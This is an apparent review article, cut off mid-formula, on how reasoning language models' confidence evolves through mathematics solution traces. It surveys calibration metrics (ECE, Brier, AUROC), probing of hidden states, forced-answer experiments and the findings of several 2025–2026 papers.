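# How reasoning models' confidence changes while they work on mathematics problems

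## What confidence means partway through a solution, and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this working a trace, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of words. The model usually writes down an answer partway through the trace and then keeps going. Since 2025, researchers have published a series of papers on how confident the model is at that point and whether that confidence is reliable. Most of the experiments use open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, partly because outsiders can inspect these models' internal activity, which they usually cannot do with commercial models.

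A model might be asked how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. In an invented but typical trace, it starts by removing the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, which leaves 300. It then writes "Wait" and notes that the subtraction removed the 100 multiples of 10 twice, so perhaps the count should be 400. It checks this with another method. A number qualifies exactly when its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, which is four digits out of ten, and four tenths of 1000 is 400. The model gives 400 as its final answer. The 300 and the 400 inside the trace are intermediate answers, and the trace and final answer together are one run. Another run on the same problem may go quite differently, because the model draws its words at random from a distribution.

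Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tracked confidence through one model's reasoning trace on a history question. The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on reasoning text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They cut the trace off at successive points and collected an answer and a confidence at each. The answer was always the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, which was correct, but the confidence changed. It rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again once he was ruled out.

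### Sixty percent confidence in a settled answer

The correct answer was 400 before the model started, so 60% confidence in an answer reflects a predictor's uncertainty rather than any randomness in the problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which.

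*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the point with the example of a person who knows what program a computer runs but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss that the person did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and thinking harder does not reduce it. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and the person has not had time to work that out. In that case, thinking alone can and should change how sure the person is.

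Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Under one of its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule until the reasoner has actually established the implication. That permits a probability of 60% but does not specify when to choose it. Garrabrant and colleagues trace a partial answer to Leonard Savage, which is to use the rate at which similar claims are true when nothing better is available. By this method, a remote digit of pi has about a 10% probability of being a 7, because about a tenth of pi's digits are 7s.

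A reasoning model working on the divisibility problem is in much the same position as the person who has not yet computed the digit. It receives no new facts while it writes, but its confidence in the answer 400 can still justifiably rise, because counting last digits was a check that could have failed.

A model's 60% confidence partway through a solution has to be checked against a frequency, and a researcher can use either of two. One is how often the model's final answers are right across many problems on which its confidence was 60%. The other is how often it ends up right on a single problem when it continues many times from the same point in the trace.

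Measuring confidence across problems can give a very different result from measuring it over repeated continuations of each partial solution. Suppose a model always solves six of ten problems, never solves the other four, and reports 60% confidence on each. Its confidence matches its success rate across the ten problems, but all ten reports are wrong over repeated continuations, because the true rates are 100% for six problems and 0% for four. The result across problems also depends on which problems are included. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model as calibrated (its confidence matches the frequency of correct answers) only with respect to a chosen distribution of questions. A model calibrated on school arithmetic may not be calibrated on olympiad problems.

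*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracks the continuation rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller relative of the model that Yoon and colleagues followed. On runs that ended correctly, the rate typically rose toward 1 in several steps, with dips in between, and some of the model's self-corrections made success less likely. A drop in confidence can therefore be justified even on a run that turns out well.

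Once the model has written an answer, continuing from it repeatedly doesn't change whether that answer is right. The 300 remains wrong, and continuing only affects which answer comes next. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes a corresponding distinction between confidence before and after a run. It argues that confidence before the reasoning starts should match the model's success rate over repeated runs on the problem, while confidence after the model has answered should predict whether that particular answer is right. A "60%" given partway through the trace with no explanation could be an estimate of either the success rate or the chance that a particular answer is right.

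### Five measures of confidence

The most direct measure is stated confidence, a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes about its own answer. Yoon and colleagues had models choose from ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Stated confidence is easy to collect, even from commercial models. But it is somewhat artificial, because several of the models they tested, including R1-Distill, rarely reasoned about their own confidence until the researchers forced them to.

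A researcher can also cut the trace short, make the model answer immediately, and measure the probability it assigns to this forced answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence by closing the model's thinking block, adding a short prefix that calls for an answer, and recording the output. This produced a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gives before any reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged across multiple-choice questions, numeric problems, search queries and the choice of a software tool.

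Forced answers need careful interpretation. In the multiple-choice and numeric tasks, Datta and colleagues found that the answer changed and then reverted within a few sentences about three times per trace. A model told to answer may also keep calculating. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which cuts traces on long arithmetic, excludes these continuations so that work the model did after the cut is not counted as work done before it.

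Researchers can measure agreement without access to the model's probabilities by sampling several answers, from the start of the problem or from one point in the trace, and taking the share that match. Answers that mean the same thing must be counted together, so Nakkiran and colleagues first use a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard form. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) treats the share as a score rather than a probability, because its lowest possible value varies with the test. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, the most common answer gets a share of about a quarter even if the model picks at random. On AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the lowest possible share is far smaller.

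Token probability is what the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes, and a researcher can read it off without interrupting anything. Entropy summarises the whole distribution over the next token instead of only the chosen one:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Token entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens split it evenly. It measures uncertainty about wording, which need not reflect uncertainty about the answer. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", though both name the same city. In mathematics, a model can likewise be uncertain how to begin a sentence while its answer stays the same.

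The last measure is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked out the intermediate answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong against the known solution. The probe then learned to predict these marks from the hidden state at the chunk's last token. Unlike stated confidence, the probe's output is not something the model itself expresses. The probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not whether the model uses that information.

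*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses several methods to estimate a model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. The aim is to detect shortcut reasoning, where the model settles on an answer early and then writes a justification for it. None of the methods did well in all the circumstances tested, so the choice among them matters in practice.

### What the confidence is a prediction of

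A confidence measure can forecast whether the current intermediate answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, or whether the model will keep its current answer. When the invented trace has just produced 300, the accurate forecasts are zero for the current answer being right, fairly high for the final answer being right, and low for the model keeping 300. If a run instead wrote 300 and never reconsidered it, the accurate forecast would be near 100% for keeping the answer but still zero for its being right. The likelihood that a model will keep its answer therefore does not, by itself, show whether the answer is right.

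Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the chance that a run will end correctly from the chance that an answer forced now would be right. In their illustration, two runs each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now helps the first run and hurts the second, a difference that can't be seen from the 50% figure alone. They estimate the chance of ending correctly by sampling fresh continuations from a given point, and the chance that an immediate answer is right by forcing one there.

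They then showed by experiment that the two can differ. On problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style questions, they took 90 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier step was wrong and gave an incorrect answer. The model was correct in 32.2% of cases when forced to answer right after this sentence, and in 93.6% when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% when it continued without the misleading sentence. So at the same point in the trace, a confidence of about 30% could be accurate for an immediate answer and one of about 94% for the final answer.

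There is a further consequence for anyone reading a graph of confidence against progress through the trace. Take a fixed set of runs. Their final results are the same whether one forecasts them a tenth of the way through or near the end, so a calibrated forecast of the final answer must have the same average at both points, namely the model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger statement. If $\Phi_t$ is the exact probability at step $t$ that the final answer will be right, then

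$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{everything written up to } t] = \Phi_t$$

The forecast already averages over everything the model might write next, so nobody can predict whether it will next rise or fall. A measure whose average climbs steadily along the trace is therefore miscalibrated somewhere as a forecast of the final answer. It may still be a good measure of whether the current answer is correct, since current answers tend to improve.

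Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, train a reader of a model's internal states on three separate questions about the same state: whether the model will end up correct if it continues, whether it would be correct if it stopped there, and which of four candidate answers it will finish with. Their models are small and reason in hidden states instead of words, but the same questions apply to written traces.

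Other work measures persistence directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, sample forced answers at each, and record the share that match the model's own final answer. A model that gave the same wrong answer from beginning to end would score 100% throughout. In their training experiments, and in a study of the number puzzle Countdown, they instead measure agreement with the correct answer, and they call both curves confidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also tracks the model's own final answer. It locates a sharp transition in the trace, often a single step, after which the probability of that answer hardly changes.

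When an answer persists, that can still be evidence that it is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished trace partway through, has the model regenerate the rest, and finds that the original answer is more likely to reappear when it is correct. But this is an empirical pattern that has to be established for each model and kind of problem.

### How researchers score confidence

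Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

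The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

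Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model that reports 0.7 confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always reports its average accuracy looks calibrated but doesn't help identify wrong answers.

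Suppose instead that the model's confidence is 0.9 whenever its answer is right and 0.5 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE rises to 0.22, because answers at 0.9 are always right and answers at 0.5 never are. But its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score falls to 0.082. Most people would prefer this model, although the other would rank higher on ECE alone.

A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. Damani and colleagues build a training reward on this property.

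The same split between ECE and AUROC appears in real results. Damani and colleagues compared several confidence measures on one trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36, which is poor, and an AUROC of 0.72. A linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues say the token probabilities are inflated because the model has typically committed to an answer during its reasoning, so little uncertainty remains when it writes the answer out.

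### Training on checkable answers, and four views of the result

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. In its basic form, this reward does not depend on the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that a correct guess earns as much as a well-reasoned correct answer, and that a wrong answer gets the same reward whether or not the model hedged. Many of the models in the experiments have had this training only indirectly. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, whereas QwQ-32B, another open model common in this work, was itself trained by reinforcement learning.

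Researchers have interpreted these findings in four ways. Yoon and colleagues find that stated confidence becomes more accurate as reasoning proceeds, and they attribute this to the checking and backtracking in the trace. In Zhang and colleagues' view, the hidden states encode whether an intermediate answer is right, but the model doesn't use this information. The work of Gai and colleagues supports a third view, that confidence builds up whether or not the answer is right and may be high before the reasoning has provided any grounds for it. A fourth view is that training drives confidence to the extremes because the rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct or incorrect. The overconfidence that Damani and colleagues report after RLVR seems to support this view.

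These views rest on different measures and targets, so more than one of them could be true. They still disagree on three questions. The first is whether an early signal tracks the solution under way or only the difficulty of the problem. A probe that had only learned to tell easy problems from hard ones would still score well above 0.5 on AUROC. The second is whether longer reasoning improves or degrades calibration. The third is whether a different reward can keep confidence calibrated without lowering accuracy.

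## The view that stated confidence becomes more accurate as reasoning proceeds

On this view, the confidence a reasoning model would state before starting work is a poor guide to whether its answer will be right, but checking and backtracking in its trace make its stated confidence more accurate. Yoon and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They tested many models, some on mathematics, but their most direct tests of how checking and backtracking affect confidence used trivia questions.

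### Reasoning models against non-reasoning models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ, which derive from Qwen2.5-32B, with Qwen2.5-Instruct. They compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. Qwen3-32B can run with its thinking mode on or off, so they compared the two modes.

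Every model got the same instructions to work out an answer, assess how likely it was to be right, and choose one of ten confidence bins. The questions came from six datasets, 1,000 from each. TriviaQA and NonambigQA consist of factual questions. The other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice tests. By the authors' count, the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

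The count seems to miss a fourth exception. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, the appendix gives R1-Distill-Qwen an ECE of 0.105, higher than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.094. The tables also give identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so one set of rows is probably a copying error, which puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

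On trivia questions, the reasoning models' better calibration can't just be a by-product of better answers, because long reasoning barely changes how many questions these models get right. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Instruct 71.8%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. Qwen2.5-Instruct, the non-reasoning model, put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bins. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a better ECE and a clearly better AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

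Calibration also depends on how the researchers ask for confidence. When they asked for a bare probability instead of one of the ten labelled bins, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, while its AUROC went up slightly. So the model still ranked its answers about as well, but its stated confidence matched its success rate much less closely.

The results for the two mathematics subsets are as follows, with each non-reasoning model listed above its reasoning counterparts.

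| Model | SuperGPQA maths: accuracy | Brier | AUROC | MMLU-Pro maths: accuracy | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.485 | 0.295 | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.170 | 0.806 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.592 | 0.218 | 0.677 | 0.785 | 0.121 | 0.842 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.642 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.820 | 0.107 | 0.824 |
| QwQ | 0.658 | 0.217 | 0.664 | 0.833 | 0.094 | 0.871 |
| GLM-4 | 0.609 | 0.256 | 0.681 | 0.802 | 0.131 | 0.794 |
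| GLM-Z1 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 0.633 | 0.861 | 0.095 | 0.783 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.590 | 0.598 | 0.243 | 0.676 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.645 | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.776 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.604 | 0.296 | 0.588 | 0.787 | 0.155 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.658 | 0.217 | 0.664 | 0.833 | 0.094 | 0.871 |

The reasoning models have better (lower) Brier scores in every pair. But they also solve more of the problems, and even a model that always reports 95% confidence gets a better score if it is right more often. One way to allow for this is to compare each model's score with a baseline of $p(1-p)$, the score it would have got by always reporting its own average accuracy $p$. On the SuperGPQA mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.295, worse than its baseline of 0.250. The other three non-reasoning models also did worse than their baselines. R1-Distill-Qwen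 scored 0.218, better than its baseline of 0.242. All the reasoning models except EXAONE-Deep did better than their baselines, but some only slightly (GLM-Z1 scored 0.216 against a baseline of 0.221).

Margins are wider on the easier MMLU-Pro questions, where QwQ scored 0.094 and its constant would have scored 0.139. Three of the four non-reasoning models also beat their constants on these questions, so the advantage of reasoning models here is one of degree.

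GLM is the exception on AUROC, where the non-reasoning GLM-4 did better than GLM-Z1 on both mathematics subsets. (The third exception Yoon and colleagues count is EXAONE on the non-mathematics part of SuperGPQA.) They attribute GLM-4's advantage to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tends to report 95% when the answer it worked out is among the options, and to pick the nearest option and report 85% when it isn't. These two confidence levels are enough to separate many right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned, which seems a little harsh, since a worked answer that matches no option is evidence of a mistake. But open-ended problems have no options to compare an answer with, so the GLM-4 result may not carry over to tests like AIME.

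### Calibration at successive points in the trace

These comparisons concern confidence at the end of a run. To test whether confidence becomes more accurate along the way, Yoon and colleagues cut each finished trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its tokens in steps of 10%. At each point they forced the model to answer and collected its stated confidence in that answer. They then computed ECE, Brier score and AUROC over all the questions at each point and fitted a straight line to each metric.

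On TriviaQA, the fitted slope for GLM-Z1 was −0.016 for ECE and +0.026 for AUROC. If the slopes are per tenth of the trace, which fits the paper's other figures, its AUROC rose by about 0.26 from start to finish. R1-Distill-Qwen improved more slowly, with slopes of −0.007 and +0.008. On NonambigQA, EXAONE-Deep's slopes were −0.016 for ECE and +0.024 for AUROC. Qwen3 in thinking mode had the weakest trend, and its improvement in ECE was not statistically significant. The non-reasoning models mostly had no significant trend, and any significant trends were towards worse calibration. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

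The test used only trivia questions because forced answers to them are about as accurate early in the trace as late. In mathematics, a model a tenth of the way through a hard problem often has no meaningful answer, so a change in calibration would reflect both better answers and better judgement of them.

They also edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to see which parts mattered. In one version, they removed the passage where the model assesses its own confidence. In the others, GPT-4.1 rewrote the trace, either deleting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" or removing every alternative and reversal, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then read the edited trace and stated its confidence again.

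| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Explicit reflection on confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives and backtracking did the most harm, and on TriviaQA it left ECE slightly worse than having no trace. Deleting the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers, because on TriviaQA it reported almost nothing except 95% and 65%, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong.

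This is good evidence that the stated confidence depends on what the trace contains, but weaker evidence that backtracking itself produces calibration. The pruned trace is a one-sided argument for the final answer, and a reader who saw only that would reasonably become more confident too.

In the last experiment, Yoon and colleagues tried to give non-reasoning models the same benefit by putting three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt as examples to imitate. Qwen2.5-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 70.9%, but its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784. GLM-4's ECE fell further, from 0.150 to 0.029, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct improved on every metric. So a model can get at least part of the benefit by writing in this style, without the training that reasoning models receive.

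The cutting, editing and imitation experiments all used TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Only the comparison of finished runs included mathematics. Making the models reason for longer than they normally would did not reliably help on trivia questions.

### Where the stated number comes from

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), in which about half the questions are mathematical, offers an explanation of why the trace should matter by contrasting two possibilities. The model might have an internal estimate of its own reliability that it can state at any time. Or it might have no access to such an estimate and have to write out the candidate answers first, then judge from the text how plausible each is compared with the others.

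The researchers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 open-ended questions, of which 134 required mathematical reasoning. Most of the mathematical questions were school problems from GSM8K, and 26 came from the 2024 AIME. The model had a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. If it tried to stop early, the researchers added "Wait" to make it continue. After reasoning, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

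Without any reasoning, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 over all the questions and 0.59 on the mathematical ones. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC on mathematical questions rose to 0.73, while accuracy rose from 27% to 56%. Over all the questions, a few hundred tokens of reasoning lowered the average confidence in wrong answers to about 80% and left the average for right answers at about 95%. This made the scores useful for ranking answers, but confidence in the wrong ones was still far too high.

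The mathematical result is harder to interpret because the question set mixes sources. A score that only separated GSM8K problems from AIME problems would get a respectable AUROC on it. However, Podolak and Verma find that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widens within each source, though the AIME trend is noisy, with only 26 questions.

For comparison, they sampled ten answers without reasoning and calculated their semantic entropy, a measure of agreement based on how widely the answers vary in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.86 on the mathematical questions. Stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to that, compared with about 200 on factual questions. However, the two scores predict the correctness of different answers, and the answers sampled without reasoning were right only a quarter of the time.

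In one test, GPT-4o-mini read R1-Distill-Qwen's trace, listed the candidate answers in it, and predicted which one the model would finally give. The test measured GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty by how evenly it spread probability over the candidates. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this uncertainty predicted R1-Distill-Qwen's mistakes almost as well as the model's own stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851 respectively. Podolak and Verma take this to mean that the stated confidence is largely a summary of the alternatives in the trace, which any competent reader could produce.

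This fits the editing experiment of Yoon and colleagues, in which confidence became less accurate once the alternatives were gone. But there are reasons for caution. The reader's scores and the model's had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, even though they did equally well overall. R1-Distill-Qwen was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the reader may have picked up on explicit remarks about confidence. The reader was also instructed to add the correct answer when listing candidates, even if the model had never considered it, which could have helped the reader notice when something was wrong.

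Podolak and Verma also go too far in concluding that the model has no latent information about its uncertainty. They show only that it can't state a useful confidence straight away. Their own semantic entropy result suggests that the model has this information before it reasons, since the spread of its answers given without reasoning predicted which of them were right. Probes of hidden states test this more directly.

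### Whether hedging in the trace matches internal confidence

If stated confidence summarises the trace, it matters whether expressions of doubt in the trace mean anything. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each step sounds with how confident the model is internally. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the wording of each step from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (certain). For internal confidence they used three estimates:

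- one based on the probabilities of the top candidates for each token
- one that combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries confidence forward from step to step
- one that resamples each step ten times from the same point and counts how many of the continuations are consistent with the original

A step counts as faithful if its wording and its internal confidence are close, whether or not it is correct.

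QwQ-32B solved 87% of the 933 text-only AIME problems in the tests, with an average decisiveness of 0.75. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% and sounded more certain, at 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, the smaller model got 6% right with a decisiveness of 0.68. Its wording was more cautious than on the AIME problems, but still far too confident for its accuracy.

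Gani and colleagues also examined how training on reasoning traces changes a model's wording. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on long mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, the median length of Llama's output rose from 1,300 tokens to 9,900 and its decisiveness fell from 0.79 to 0.63, but its internal confidence did not fall. The estimate based on hidden states stayed at 0.88, and the token-based one rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.97 to 0.75, and its internal confidence fell less. The fine-tuned models had learned to write "wait" and "let me check" much more often than their internal confidence warranted.

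The match also did not reliably improve as the trace went on. Averaged over the study's five datasets, it improved for QwQ and got slightly worse for the smaller DeepSeek model. The result also depends heavily on how the model's confidence is estimated. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the resampling-based one, and it is hard to say which estimate better reflects what the model believes.

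AIME is text mathematics, so these results apply directly to the models and problems this report covers. However, Gani and colleagues did not ask for a probability that the answer was right, so a model could hedge far too much while reasoning and still state an accurate probability at the end. The study does undermine a simple version of the view, in which each "maybe" in the trace reflects a real drop in confidence. The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues had already suggested this, because R1-Distill-Qwen ranked its answers better without its hedging phrases.

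### Whether stated confidence responds to the trace

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view more directly. The researchers studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, mostly on mathematics problems with diagrams. Their main models were Qwen3-VL-Instruct, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and VL-Calibration, a version given further reinforcement learning to make its stated confidence more accurate. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, to detect small changes.

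In one experiment, researchers searched the traces for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". They cut the trace just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, and elicited the model's confidence at both points. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and in 49% for VL-Calibration. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after it expressed doubt.

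A responsive model's confidence shouldn't fall at every expression of doubt, so this result is less damaging than it looks. At both cuts, Yang and colleagues supplied the model's final answer and asked for confidence in that answer. In the divisibility example, the model writes "Wait" just after reaching 300 and goes on to find 400. The doubt concerns 300, so confidence in 400 should rise. Other doubts lead away from a correct answer or leave the answer unchanged, so a sensible model's confidence would rise at some of these points and fall at others. The large share of cases with almost no movement is harder to explain, at least for the base model.

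They also replaced parts of the trace with alternatives and measured how far the distribution of confidence ratings shifted. When they replaced the reasoning with a different route to the same answer, the shift was negligible in only 18–23% of comparisons for the 4-billion-parameter base model, so its confidence usually did respond. For VL-Calibration, the share was 34–48%. But two sound solutions to the same problem should lead to similar confidence.

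A better test compared the model's confidence in a good solution with its confidence in a version that had a single arithmetic or logical error, an altered description of the image, or an altered final answer. Averaged over the three kinds of error, the 4-billion-parameter base model was only 0.059 more confident in the good version, and VL-Calibration only 0.053. The changes were subtle. Altered reasoning typically differed from the original in about 1% of its words, and a separate model asked to pick out the flawed reasoning succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, a model that checked its working before stating its confidence should have lowered its confidence more.

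In another experiment, Yang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to some or all of its trace when it stated its confidence. Hiding part of the trace lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. They take this as a sign that the trace hardly matters. The result would also be expected if reading the trace reduces initial overconfidence, as it did in Podolak and Verma's experiment. Average confidence can't distinguish between these explanations, because a useful trace should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, and the two effects may cancel out.

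The study does show that good calibration scores don't prove a model is attending to the working. Across ten benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter VL-Calibration model had an ECE of 0.116 and an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.432 and 0.537 for the base model, but it was no better at detecting planted errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could score well on calibration by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty, without inspecting the particular solution. This could also explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

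It is uncertain how far this applies to text mathematics. The models are much smaller than those Yoon and colleagues used, and some of their errors come from misreading diagrams, which text problems don't have. The study does cite a similar result from text-only work. In *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026), stated confidence stayed almost unchanged when the answer was swapped and the question was kept. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's confidence clearly changed when Yoon and colleagues edited its traces, though only on trivia. A closer test would take text-only mathematics traces from a model of that size, cut them before and after each expression of doubt, and ask for the model's confidence in the answer it had at that point. None of these four papers includes such a test.

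## The view that hidden states register correctness that the model does not act on

Zhang and colleagues claim that a reasoning model's hidden states carry information about whether the intermediate answer it has just reached is right. They also claim that the model fails to use this information, because it keeps checking answers that a probe already scores as very likely right. They have good evidence for the first claim, at least on familiar kinds of mathematics problem. The second claim is much less secure because it rests mainly on one experiment about stopping early.

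### How the probe is built

Zhang and colleagues split each trace into chunks, had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the answer in each chunk right or wrong, and trained their probe on those labels. A new chunk starts at any of seven expressions, including "double-check" and "another way". If a chunk reaches no answer, they merge it with the nearest one that does. The invented trace about divisibility by 2 and 5 would give three chunks. The first reaches 300 and would be labeled wrong, the second reaches 400, and the third reaches 400 again by counting last digits.

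The probe reads only the model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk. It has at most one hidden layer, of 16 or 32 units. In many cases the researchers' search over settings selected no hidden layer, which makes the probe a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of the state's components into a probability. This simplicity matters because a large probe might learn to do some of the checking itself, while a linear one can do little more than read out information already in the hidden state.

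Most intermediate answers are right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share is 77% of the training chunks. To stop the probe from simply labelling everything right, the researchers weighted its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(w\alpha\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr)$$

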